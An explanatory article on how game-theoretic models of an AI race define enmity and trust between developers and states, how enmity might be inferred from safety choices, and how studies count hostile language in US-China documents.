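# Measuring enmity and trust between competing AI developers and states

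## What enmity and trust mean in models of an AI race

An AI race is a competition to be first to build a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system, in which competitors can gain speed by giving up safety. Economists, philosophers and political scientists study such races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Many of their models use a single number, called enmity, for how bad a racer thinks it would be to lose to a rival. Trust is a racer's belief about how likely a rival is to build AI safely, and to keep an agreement if others keep it. Enmity and trust can vary independently, and a racer with no enmity may still race hard.

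### The race model

The usual starting point is *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes several teams competing to build the first AI and assumes that this AI will be powerful enough to make finishing first very valuable. The journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016, and researchers still build on the work. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates how much competition speeds up AI development.

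Each team in the model has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. It also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because their AIs are never switched on.

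Suppose a strong team has a capability of 0.8 and sets its safety at 0.9, for a score of −0.1. A weaker team with a capability of 0.6 cuts its safety to 0.5 and scores 0.1. The weaker team wins, and the chance of disaster is one in two. If it had also set its safety at 0.9, it would have scored −0.3 and lost, and the chance of disaster would have been one in ten.

How often a team can win by cutting corners in this way depends on the capability weight, μ. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, while its precautions can change its score by at most 1. If μ is 10, the more skilled team usually wins, whatever safety levels the teams choose. If μ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal in skill and the team that takes the most risk wins. Armstrong and colleagues then calculated the Nash equilibrium, the set of safety levels at which no team could do better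 by changing its own.

### Enmity as a payoff

In the model, a team chooses according to its utility, which is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team's utility is 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward that rival.

Enmity, e, is the loss a racer suffers when a rival succeeds safely, divided by the loss it suffers in a disaster. Both losses are measured relative to the racer's own success. At e = 0, the racer does not care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's safe success is as bad as disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

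A racer's enmity, e, can be found from a choice between a rival's certain, safe success and a victory for the racer that carries a probability p of disaster. The rival's success is worth 1 − e to the racer and the risky victory is worth 1 − p, so if the racer is indifferent between them, e = p. For example, a chief executive who would accept at most a 20% chance of disaster to avoid a rival's safe success has an enmity of 0.2. This choice follows from the definition of enmity and does not come from a published survey.

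The question cannot measure enmity above 1, since p cannot exceed 1. Armstrong and colleagues noted that enmity could in principle be higher, for teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to the other's victory, but they set those values aside. Their range also excludes negative values, which would describe a team that would rather see a rival win than win itself.

Because e is a fraction, it depends both on how much the racer minds losing and on how bad it thinks disaster would be. A government that values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 60 and a disaster at 0 has an enmity of 40/100, or 0.4. If it comes to believe that a disaster would mean human extinction and lowers the value it gives disaster to −300, its enmity falls to 40/400, or 0.1, although its attitude to the rival has not changed.

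This matters when comparing models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly everything. A state that loses the race without a disaster receives 1 − W, where W is the "winner's advantage". If there is a disaster, a state receives −C, where C is a separate cost. The paper presents the freedom to make C larger than 1 as a departure from the older model. But on the older model's scale, these payoffs give an enmity, e, of W/(1 + C), so a large C and a small e describe the same preferences. A state that would lose everything by coming second (W = 1) has an enmity of 0.5 if C is 1 and 0.2 if C is 4.

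### Trust as a belief

The indifference question stipulates that the rival's success is safe. Real racers have no such guarantee, and this is where trust comes in. Write t for the safety level that a racer expects of its rival. If the racer wins, it can expect s. If the rival wins, it can expect t(1 − e), the chance that all goes well multiplied by what a rival's success is worth. The gain from winning is the difference:

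gain = s − t(1 − e)

Armstrong and colleagues needed only a simpler form, s × e, because they used it for the case in which everyone chooses the same level of safety. The general form follows from the payoffs in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which presents a version of the model for states, with a separate safety variable for each side.

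Two racers can have the same gain for quite different reasons:

| | Own safety (s) | Safety expected of rival (t) | Enmity (e) | Gain from winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrustful racer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Hostile racer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

A distrustful racer would be just as happy for its rival to succeed, and races only because it expects the rival to be careless. A hostile racer minds losing even though it thinks its rival is as careful as itself. The two cannot be told apart by how much each stands to gain from winning, but an honest inspection of the rival's safety work might completely reassure the distrustful racer and would not change the hostile racer's attitude.

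The same confusion can affect answers to the indifference question, which assumes that the rival's success would be certain and safe. If the distrustful racer instead imagines the rival performing as it really expects, it will accept a 40% chance of disaster to win the race itself, and an interviewer would record an enmity of 0.4 when the true value is 0.

The gain can also be negative. A racer with a safety level of 0.9 and no enmity, facing a rival it rates at 0.95, does better by letting the rival win. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) quotes a promise of this kind that OpenAI made in 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The promise applies only if the rival meets both a condition on e ("value-aligned")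 and a condition on t ("safety-conscious").

Askell and colleagues studied the other half of trust, whether a rival will keep its side of a bargain. In their game, two companies can each "cooperate", by developing AI responsibly, or "defect". Trust is the probability that one company assigns to the other's cooperating. They treated trust as separate from the game's four payoffs but included enmity in the payoffs, because it makes the outcome worse for a company that cooperates while its rival races ahead. A company should cooperate when its trust is above a threshold that the payoffs determine. They added that trust and incentives reinforce each other. For example, a company that sees a rival's incentives to cooperate improve has reason to trust it more.

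Roussel and colleagues found the same structure between states. In one region of their model, which they call Trust, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each fears pausing alone. Combining the model's payoffs with the rule from Askell and colleagues shows how much trust the states need at a given level of enmity. The figures below are for two equally capable states and use two settings from Roussel and colleagues, a 15% chance of disaster if the winner has raced and low technological uncertainty.

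| Enmity (e) | How likely the rival must be to pause before pausing is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | Any probability will do |
| 0.15 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 48% |
| 0.35 | 85% |
| 0.39 or more | No probability is high enough |

The exact numbers depend on the assumed risk, so the pattern is more informative. A state can reasonably pause without trusting anyone when enmity is low, but at high enmity even complete trust is not enough to justify a pause. Between these extremes, a modest change in enmity greatly changes how much trust an agreement needs.

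### Hostility and stakes

"Enmity" is a slightly misleading name, because the number covers more than ill feeling. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it as the opportunity cost of losing, which may be high for two reasons. One is an existing rivalry. They write that the United States government set aside some of Robert Oppenheimer's concerns about the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. They suppose, reasonably, that it would have accepted less risk had the competitor been Britain. The other reason is that the technology itself may make losing dangerous. By contrast, even bitter enemies would not cut many corners to build a new fighter jet first, because coming second would do them little harm.

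So two competitors on good terms can still have a high e if the winner takes everything, and a small prize can give hostile competitors a low e. Measuring only what competitors feel or say about each other will miss the part of e that comes from the stakes.

Limited laboratory evidence suggests that people can race unsafely without any quarrel. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. Falling behind pushed participants toward the unsafe option, and their measured taste for risk did not explain their choices. However, the experiment does not show that e was zero, because a player who stands to gain by getting ahead also stands to lose from a rival's success.

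Enmity depends partly on the stakes, so a contract can change it. Bova and colleagues examined a "windfall clause", under which AI developers promise in advance to donate a share of any extremely large profits to good causes. A loser that values those causes then gains something from the winner's success. Suppose the promised share is half, and companies regard money going to the good causes as 20% as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues' formula then multiplies enmity by 0.5/0.9, so an enmity of 0.6 falls to about 0.33. The companies don't have to like each other any better, but they do have to believe that the winner will pay.

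Some models contain a similar number that cannot be converted into e. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient". The coefficient is the amount of security the country loses for each unit of its rival's capability. The formula has no term for disaster, so this loss cannot be expressed as a fraction of the loss from a disaster.

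### Why the number matters

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, lowering enmity lowers the risk of disaster, whether teams know everyone's capabilities, only their own, or nobody's. Armstrong and colleagues also thought that people could reduce enmity, whereas the importance of skill relative to risk-taking is largely a fact about the technology. They suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims.

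These remedies act on different quantities. A merger lowers e by giving both sides a share in the success. Evidence that a rival is careful raises t without changing e, and it works best between competitors who are not very hostile to begin with. If a racer's expectation of its rival's safety rises by 0.1, its gain from winning falls by 0.1 when e is 0, but by only 0.02 when e is 0.8. When e is 1, the gain does not change, because a racer that regards a rival's safe success as a disaster has no reason to care how safe the rival is.

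The degree of hostility may also affect who takes the risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In this model, a laggard facing a moderately adversarial leader does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

Today, these ideas might apply to companies and governments. The most prominent American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and their Chinese counterparts include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Writers who treat the race as a contest between states usually mean the governments of the United States and China, as in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity toward every other team, and mentioned different levels between different teams as a possible refinement. That refinement is hard to avoid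 with these competitors, because Anthropic might mind a victory by OpenAI much less than one by Alibaba, or much more, and OpenAI might not mind a victory by Anthropic to the same degree. With eight developers and two governments, the model would need ninety values of e, one for each competitor's enmity toward each of the others.

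## Inferring enmity from how much safety racers give up

If enmity makes racers cut corners on safety, an observer might be able to infer their enmity from how much safety they give up to improve their chances of winning. Economists similarly infer what people value from what they buy, a method called revealed preference. The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives an exact relation between a team's enmity, e, and the safety level it chooses, s, so an observer who knew s could in principle solve for e. The relation depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities.

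### From enmity to safety

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to reality, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since all n teams have the same information, they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is the capability weight. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk, ε, of causing a disaster. This costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives:

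s = μ/(en)

If μ is larger than en, the formula gives a number above 1, and the teams take every precaution. The same cap applies to the formulas below.

Next, suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Stronger teams can afford to be more careful, so s rises with x. Write s′ for the rate at which it rises. A team wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, so a cut of ε in safety costs it ε(x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. The cut also lets it overtake rivals that are slightly stronger, and this is worth εse(n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/[(1 − s′)μⁿ⁻¹]. Setting the two equal leaves se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), and the solution is:

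s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

With two teams, this is just x/(1 + e).

Finally, suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. Only the top two teams matter, and the leader's margin over the runner-up is Δ. To win, the runner-up must set its safety at least Δ below the leader's. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can raise its own safety until these are equal:

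s = Δ/e

The table gives the resulting risk of disaster for two teams when μ is 1. In the last two rows, the risk is an average over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What each team knows | Safety level | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 0.67 | 0.42 |

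Halving enmity to e = 0.5 removes the risk when the teams know nothing about capabilities, but reduces it by only a sixth when each knows its own. Behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to enmity, because it also depends on what the teams know. At e = 0.5, if two teams that knew nothing learned each other's capabilities, the risk would rise from 0 to 0.42 with no change in enmity.

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why information about capabilities has mixed effects. Two states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while two that learn they are close cut safety drastically to get ahead. In the model, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

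### From safety back to enmity

Rearranging the formulas gives an estimate of e. Suppose an observer sees a leader with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.5 racing against one rival with a capability of 0.4, and somehow knows that μ is 1.

| What each team knows | Formula for e | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(ns) | 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1.0 |
| Only its own capability | (x/s − 1)/(n − 1) | 0.6/0.5 − 1 = 0.2 |
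| Everyone's capability | Δ/s | 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 |

A team that thinks losing is as bad as disaster could behave the same way as one that only mildly minds losing, so an observer can't estimate enmity without knowing what the teams knew.

When nobody knows any team's capability, an observer can infer only the combination en/μ from the teams' safety level. If μ is 0.8, for example, four teams with an enmity of 0.25 and two teams with an enmity of 0.5 both choose a safety level of 0.8. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the number of teams, and people disagree about who is a serious contender. If μ is 1 and the observed safety level is 0.5, e is 1 with two contenders and 0.25 with eight.

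When teams know only their own capability, enmity has a rather small effect on the safety level they choose. In a two-team race, a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.3 if e is 1, and its safety rises only to 0.6 as e approaches 0. Small errors in measuring capability therefore cause large errors in the estimate of e. If the leader in the table had a capability of 0.7 instead of 0.6, the estimate of e would double to 0.4.

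With two teams and μ at 1, a one-in-three risk of disaster remains even as e approaches 0, because the teams' scores bunch together as enmity falls. A team that takes a little more care then drops behind weaker rivals that take less, and it would rather win than let them win. This motive is closer to distrust than to hostility, although the model has no separate term for trust.

When all capabilities are public, enmity is simple to estimate as long as the leader gives up some safety. If the leader takes every precaution, the observer learns only that e is no greater than the margin Δ, which is useful only when the race is close. A margin of 0.1 rules out any enmity above 0.1, but a margin of 0.9 rules out almost nothing, because a leader that far ahead would have no reason to cut corners even against a bitter rival.

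An observer who infers enmity from the leader's safety level is measuring the runner-up's enmity, the e in Δ/e, because the leader's safety depends on how tempted the runner-up is to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues could ignore this because they gave all teams the same enmity. If enmity differs between teams, a leader's carelessness may be evidence that the runner-up hates to lose, and only weak evidence of the leader's own enmity.

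### What an observer would have to measure

The safety level, s, is a probability that nobody can observe before the AI exists, and afterwards there will be only one outcome to learn from. Observers can see some of its inputs, such as the number of people working on safety, the length of testing and the launches a company delays. But six weeks of testing might raise s from 0.5 to 0.9 or from 0.90 to 0.91, depending on how hard the problem is and how good the tests are. A developer might also have a low s because nobody knows how to do better, whereas in the model every team can choose an s of 1 if it is willing to slow down.

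Outsiders can often measure the margin, Δ, only in part, because they can test the models that developers release but don't know how good the unreleased ones are. Δ also has to be in the same units as safety. Converting a three-month lead into Δ requires knowing how much safety the rival would have to give up to gain three months.

The inference should also use the margin that the racers believed they had. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a remark by Albert Einstein, published in 1947, that he would not have helped the bomb project if he had known that Germany's attempt would fail. The Americans acted as if their margin was small, but it was large. An observer who divided the true margin by the safety they chose would overestimate enmity.

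The capability weight, μ, is the hardest of the three to estimate. It describes the range of capabilities the teams might have had, compared with how far a team can get by taking risks. One could estimate it by watching many similar races, but there is only one race to build the first very powerful AI. μ also may not be fixed. Armstrong and colleagues suggested favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. If μ differs between lines of research, it can change when developers move from one to another, and safety would then fall or rise while enmity stayed the same.

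Luck adds another unknown. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability exp(mk₁)/[exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]. The number m is the race's "decisiveness". At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the higher score becomes certain to win. When neither state knows any capability, each chooses:

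s = μ/(2eD)

Here D depends on m and μ, and runs from 0 in a race of pure luck to 1 in a race that the higher score always wins. Suppose that an observer has measured both s and μ at 0.5. The formula then gives these estimates:

| How often a lead of 0.1 wins | Decisiveness (m) | Estimated enmity (e) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Unlimited | 0.50 |
| 73% of the time | 10 | 0.69 |
| 62% of the time | 5 | 0.98 |

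A racer has less reason to sacrifice safety when luck can keep the leader from winning, so the same sacrifice implies a stronger wish to win. An observer who ignored luck could underestimate enmity by half.

Changes in safety may be easier to interpret than levels. If capabilities are public and the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while its margin Δ stays the same, an observer can infer that enmity e has doubled without knowing μ. But margins seldom stay the same in a race, and halving Δ has the same effect on safety as doubling e.

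### What a laggard's conduct reveals

*Safety Not Guaranteed* follows two states over time, whereas each racer in the formulas above makes only one choice. Each state can use a risky technology now or wait until it has learned to make the technology safer, and the state that is behind may catch up while it waits. As in the simpler model, more enmity can raise the risk of disaster but never lowers it.

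The main result is that a lagging state cuts corners on safety when the states are highly adversarial and it is close enough to the leader for the gamble to have a real chance of success. If either condition is missing, it does not cut corners unless it catches up.

A laggard that catches up can lower or raise the shared risk, depending on the level of enmity. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the risk falls because the laggard no longer has to give up as much safety to compete. The risk rises when enmity is lower, because a laggard that had been holding back starts to race.

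These results suggest a test that is rougher than the formulas but perhaps more practical, because it needs no exact value for μ or s. If a state is somewhat behind and takes risks that it would not take when level, its enmity is probably high. Restraint does not show that enmity is low, though, because a laggard might also hold back if it had no real chance of winning.

Even risk-taking is an unreliable sign of enmity, because safety research changes how much risk racers are willing to take. People often take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which is called risk compensation. A driver might go faster after fitting better brakes, for example. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that risk compensation can weaken or even reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer when states are not yet using them. A state might therefore start using a dangerous system because its engineers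 had made it somewhat safer, and an observer might mistake this for growing hostility.

### Unsafe play between strangers

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han avoids some of these problems because the safety choices, the margin and the payoffs are visible in a laboratory game. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

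Each participant played the part of a company in a technological race against an anonymous stranger. In every round, both chose between safe and unsafe development, with these results:

| Own choice | Payoff if rival is safe | Payoff if rival is unsafe | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 step |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 steps |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had made the most progress won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Losers faced no risk of a setback, but a winner who had played unsafe could suffer one and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

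From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The preplanned comparison of the 60% and 90% groups showed practically no difference (Cohen's d = −0.03, where 0.2 counts as small). The 10% group differed from each of the others by a small to moderate amount (d = 0.34 and 0.32).

The firmest result was that participants responded to their rival's last move. After a round in which only the rival had played unsafe, a participant's odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high as after a round in which both had played safe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that of falling behind, is much weaker. After rounds in which both had played safe, each step behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048). The effect was no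 longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices, and it was in the opposite direction in a simpler analysis. They had not planned any of these analyses in advance, and they caution against treating them as evidence of causation.

The players could hardly have had a grudge against each other, but the prize gave them a high e in the model's sense. Consider a player who has earned 15 units from the rounds. Winning would bring the total to 115, losing would leave it at 15, and a setback would reduce it to 0. Compared with winning, losing leaves the player 100 units worse off and a setback leaves the player 115 units worse off, so e is 100/115, or 0.87. The experiment doesn't match the race model exactly, because a setback in the experiment hurts only the winner, whereas a disaster in the model hurts everyone. Still, the experiment shows how high enmity can be when the stakes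 alone produce it. Someone who inferred a high e from the unsafe play would be right about the payoffs but wrong to conclude that the players were hostile.

Even that inference would be shaky, because unsafe play also paid 1.4 units more in every round, whatever the rival did, so participants may have chosen it for the immediate money. The experiment cannot separate this motive from the wish to win, since all groups competed for the same prize under the same rules. Paying the loser 50 units would lower e from 0.87 to 0.43 for the player above, and would show whether behaviour changes with it. Pairing some participants with people they dislike would then show how much ill feeling adds to unsafe play.

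The results also cast doubt on an assumption behind all the formulas, that racers play the equilibrium. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated the equilibrium for a reduced game with four simple strategies. When the maximum risk was 90%, the only equilibrium strategy was to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Two players who both did this would never play unsafe, but the participants played unsafe more than half the time. Anyone who inverted an equilibrium formula might well attribute the difference to enmity. AI companies and governments have more expertise and more time to think than people earning a few pounds online, so they may come closer to the equilibrium, but nobody has tested this.

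### Racing because the other side might not stop

Participants' tendency to copy their rivals suggests that expectations may matter as much as preferences. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) develops this idea in a model of two companies that keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop. Each advance at the frontier adds to the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. A company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. It has no other preference about who wins, and the two companies are interchangeable in the model.

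When the danger is high compared with the profit from going further, each company wants to stop if the other stops too. Fudenberg and Koh introduce their model with an example from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer there asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. If both meant what they said, their companies' continued racing is poor evidence that either would regard the other's success as a disaster.

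In the model, slow detection or low trust can keep such companies racing. A company that stops loses ground until its rival notices, so if noticing takes too long, neither may want to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh define trust as the probability a company gives to its rival being rational, rather than a type that never stops.

If one unit of time in their worked example is a year, disaster strikes at an average rate of once a year while the race continues. If a company also takes two years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, their formulas imply that both companies race until disaster when each thinks the other is less than about 9% likely to be rational. Above about 17%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. These thresholds are low because the assumed danger is so great.

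Between 9% and 17%, there is one equilibrium in which two rational companies stop immediately and another in which they race until disaster. Two pairs of companies with the same payoffs and the same level of trust could therefore behave in opposite ways. In that range, an observer could not infer enmity from conduct alone, however accurately they measured that conduct.

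## Counting hostile language in news and official documents

Researchers often can't tell from competitors' conduct why they race, so they also study what competitors say about each other. Politicians, officials and journalists write more than anyone can read, so researchers count how often a hostile idea or tone appears and track the count over time. Most of these counts cover US-China relations as a whole, and only a few concern AI.

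### How text becomes a score

A researcher first chooses a corpus (the texts to count) and then defines what to look for. This may be a frame, a way of describing a subject, such as AI development as a race, or it may be a stance, a speaker's attitude toward someone. A keyword search, a team of human coders or a language model then labels each text. Finally, the researcher checks a sample of the labels and plots the share of texts with the label in each month or year.

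Choosing which documents to count takes judgment. For *Studying the narrative of US policy towards China* (2023), Zhang and Wang searched the website of the US Congress for bills from 2017 to the start of 2023 that contained "China" or "Chinese". They found 2,229, then removed 477 amendments and 248 bills that had little to do with China, such as those on protecting the culture of Chinese Americans. The remaining bills numbered 166 in the first two-year Congress, 480 in the second and 858 in the third. This fivefold rise shows that Congress paid more attention to China. To learn whether that attention was hostile, Zhang and Wang had to analyse the words and topics in the bills, and they found a persistently negative view of China.

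Mistakes in labelling can distort a trend as well as a level. Let p be the true share of hostile texts, m the proportion of them that the method misses, and f the proportion of other texts that it wrongly marks as hostile. Then:

measured share = p(1 − m) + f(1 − p)

Suppose the share of hostile articles in a corpus rises from 2% to 4%, and the method misses half of them and wrongly marks 1% of the other articles as hostile. The measured share rises from about 2% to about 3%, so a doubling looks like a 50% increase. When hostile articles are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce as many false cases as true ones.

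### The competition frame in American news

In *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted how often American news used four "frames" to describe AI. They searched 7.9 million English-language articles that 325 American sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. The most common frame in these articles, with 1,702 uses, was the "competition frame", which describes AI development as a race between two or more actors. The others concerned mass unemployment (688 uses), an economic gold rush (670) and killer robots (480).

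A computer recorded the competition frame wherever a term such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "battle" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican House member telling a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence." This sentence would count because only 16 characters separate the two terms, but it would not if the speaker had said "the People's Republic of China" instead of "China". A report on a student AI competition might also count, because "competition" was one of the terms.

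Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 articles by hand and found six that contained one of the four frames but that the computer had missed. At that rate of 2.4%, the computer would have missed about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 articles it left unmarked, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. Because the sample was so small, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 1,100 to 6,300.

The study also shows why researchers plot a frame's share of articles instead of its raw count. The competition frame appeared in 1.3% of articles about AI in 2020, about the same as its average over the nine years, and its share had peaked in 2015. But because articles about AI had multiplied, the frame appeared 728 times in 2020, 43% of its uses in the whole period, and a chart of the raw counts would suggest that rivalry had surged.

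Shares can also mislead, because they depend on the mix of sources. PR Newswire, a service that distributes companies' press releases, supplied 28% of the articles about AI, and two similar services supplied another 15%. Imbrie and colleagues' figures imply that the frame appeared in about 1.1% of PR Newswire's AI articles and 2.8% of those in *The New York Times*. If companies put out more press releases that mention AI, the overall share falls even if journalists' coverage doesn't change. The database also lacked *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*.

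A larger problem for measuring enmity is that the frame covers races between companies as well as between states, so the 1.3% figure combines Google's competition with other companies and the United States' rivalry with China. AI companies made up 36% of the organisations mentioned in articles with the frame, US government bodies 17% and foreign governments 1.4%. Google was mentioned most often. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that later researchers separate rivalry between states from companies' competition for talent.

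### What human coders add

Human readers can notice why a writer uses a phrase. For an earlier study, *Mainframes* (2020), CSET searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, *Foreign Affairs* and the military news site Defense One for the competition frame, and sorted its uses by purpose. Most writers who used the frame did so to explain the state of the world, but a growing share of articles used it to call for action or to criticise the frame itself. A simple count gives the same weight to a senator's call to win an arms race and a columnist's warning that such talk is dangerous.

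Human coders also seem to find the frame much more often than a keyword search does. Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021), in *RheFrameDetect*, trained software to detect it, using about 19,000 articles that a commercial annotation company had labelled under guidelines developed with CSET. In the part of the sample that came from the same news database, the coders found the frame in 649 of 9,984 articles about AI, or 6.5%, roughly five times the rate from the keyword search. The search probably missed many uses of the frame, but the two samples differ, so this comparison can't show exactly how many.

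Two coders independently labelled a tenth of the articles to test their agreement. They agreed on 97% of whole articles and 87% of paragraphs. Most texts do not contain the frame, so coders can agree often just by leaving most of them unmarked. In the articles with the frame, the coders marked about 7% of paragraphs. Two people who each marked 7% at random would agree on 87% of paragraphs. If the published figure is a plain percentage, the coders agreed on paragraphs no more often than chance would produce. For whole articles, chance would produce about 88% agreement, well below the 97% they achieved. The coders apparently agreed on which articles were about competition but not on which passages made them so.

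The frame is also a poor measure of hostility. Under the coders' instructions, a friendly contest raises the score, while a hostile act by one party can leave it unchanged. For example, a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating Facebook and DeepMind in speech-processing competitions counted, but one about a company "besieged" by an American effort to win over key allies did not, because it described the actions of only one side.

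### When did Washington and Beijing turn hostile?

Two studies from August 2026 measure attitudes more directly. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* used Gemini, Google's language model, to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025 by how each country described the other. This produced a separate daily record for each country, which suits the race model better than a single index because one side's enmity need not match the other's. The study found that American uncertainty about China's intentions steadily gave way to a conviction that China was a competitor or a "revisionist", a state that wants to change the international order. Washington's language turned lastingly adversarial in March 2018, and Beijing's did in May 2019.

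The second study finds a much longer decline. Geyiktepe and Rodrik (2026), in *The China Backlash*, measured how often presidential and congressional records, newspapers, social media and think tank reports discussed China, and how positive or negative the language was. Presidential language has become steadily less favourable since the early 2000s, long before Donald Trump took office. The other sources were already negative in the decades before that, and over about twenty years presidents' tone came to match theirs.

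Other researchers have dated the change from different texts. Arezki, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Import competition and U.S. sentiment toward China*, used an index based on news. Lim, Ito and Zhang (2025), in *Unpacking China's Wolf Warrior Diplomacy*, studied press conferences at China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The results of all four studies can be set side by side:

| Texts | Finding |
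|---|---|
| US presidential documents | Steady decline since the early 2000s |
| US Congress, news media, social media and think tanks | Negative even before the 2000s |
| US news, in a separate index | Most favourable in 2007, then negative |
| US documents classified by Gemini | Lastingly adversarial from March 2018 |
| Chinese documents classified by Gemini | Lastingly adversarial from May 2019 |
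| Chinese Foreign Ministry press conferences | Markedly more negative from July 2019 |

The two Chinese dates are only two months apart despite coming from different methods, so a turn in mid-2019 seems fairly well established. The American dates differ by more than a decade, partly because the studies measure different things. Tone can worsen for years before officials start calling a country an adversary. But the two news measures also differ on whether coverage before 2007 was favourable. The zero point of a sentiment score depends on the sources and on which words count as positive or negative, so changes in the score are more informative than its level.

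Using language models to label documents may also bias comparisons between countries, because the models can treat the same question about China differently depending on the language of the prompt. A model might rate a Chinese sentence as more or less hostile than its English translation. If it underrates hostility in Chinese, Beijing will appear to turn hostile later than it did. Researchers could test for this by translating a sample of documents in each language into the other, labelling the translations, and comparing the labels with the originals.

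### Who hardened first

*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* also examines what preceded Beijing's change of tone, and finds that confrontational statements from the United States predicted later Chinese hostility toward it. The researchers tested three other possible explanations by tracking how Chinese documents described China. Rising nationalism, growing confidence in China's power and a new view of its interests did not predict later hostility.

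"Predict" here means that past values of one series help forecast another, which does not show that one causes the other. American officials tend to speak harshly at about the time they act harshly. In May 2019, for instance, the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods and restricted sales to the telecommunications company Huawei. Beijing may have been responding to these measures rather than to the statements announcing them. To separate the effects of statements from those of policy, a researcher would need periods when American statements became harsher but policy did not.

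Geyiktepe and Rodrik examined the American side and found no evidence that presidents set the tone for the country. Hostile narratives seem to have spread from the wider public debate to the White House. If both studies are right, American presidents took up a hostility that already existed at home, and Beijing then responded to it.

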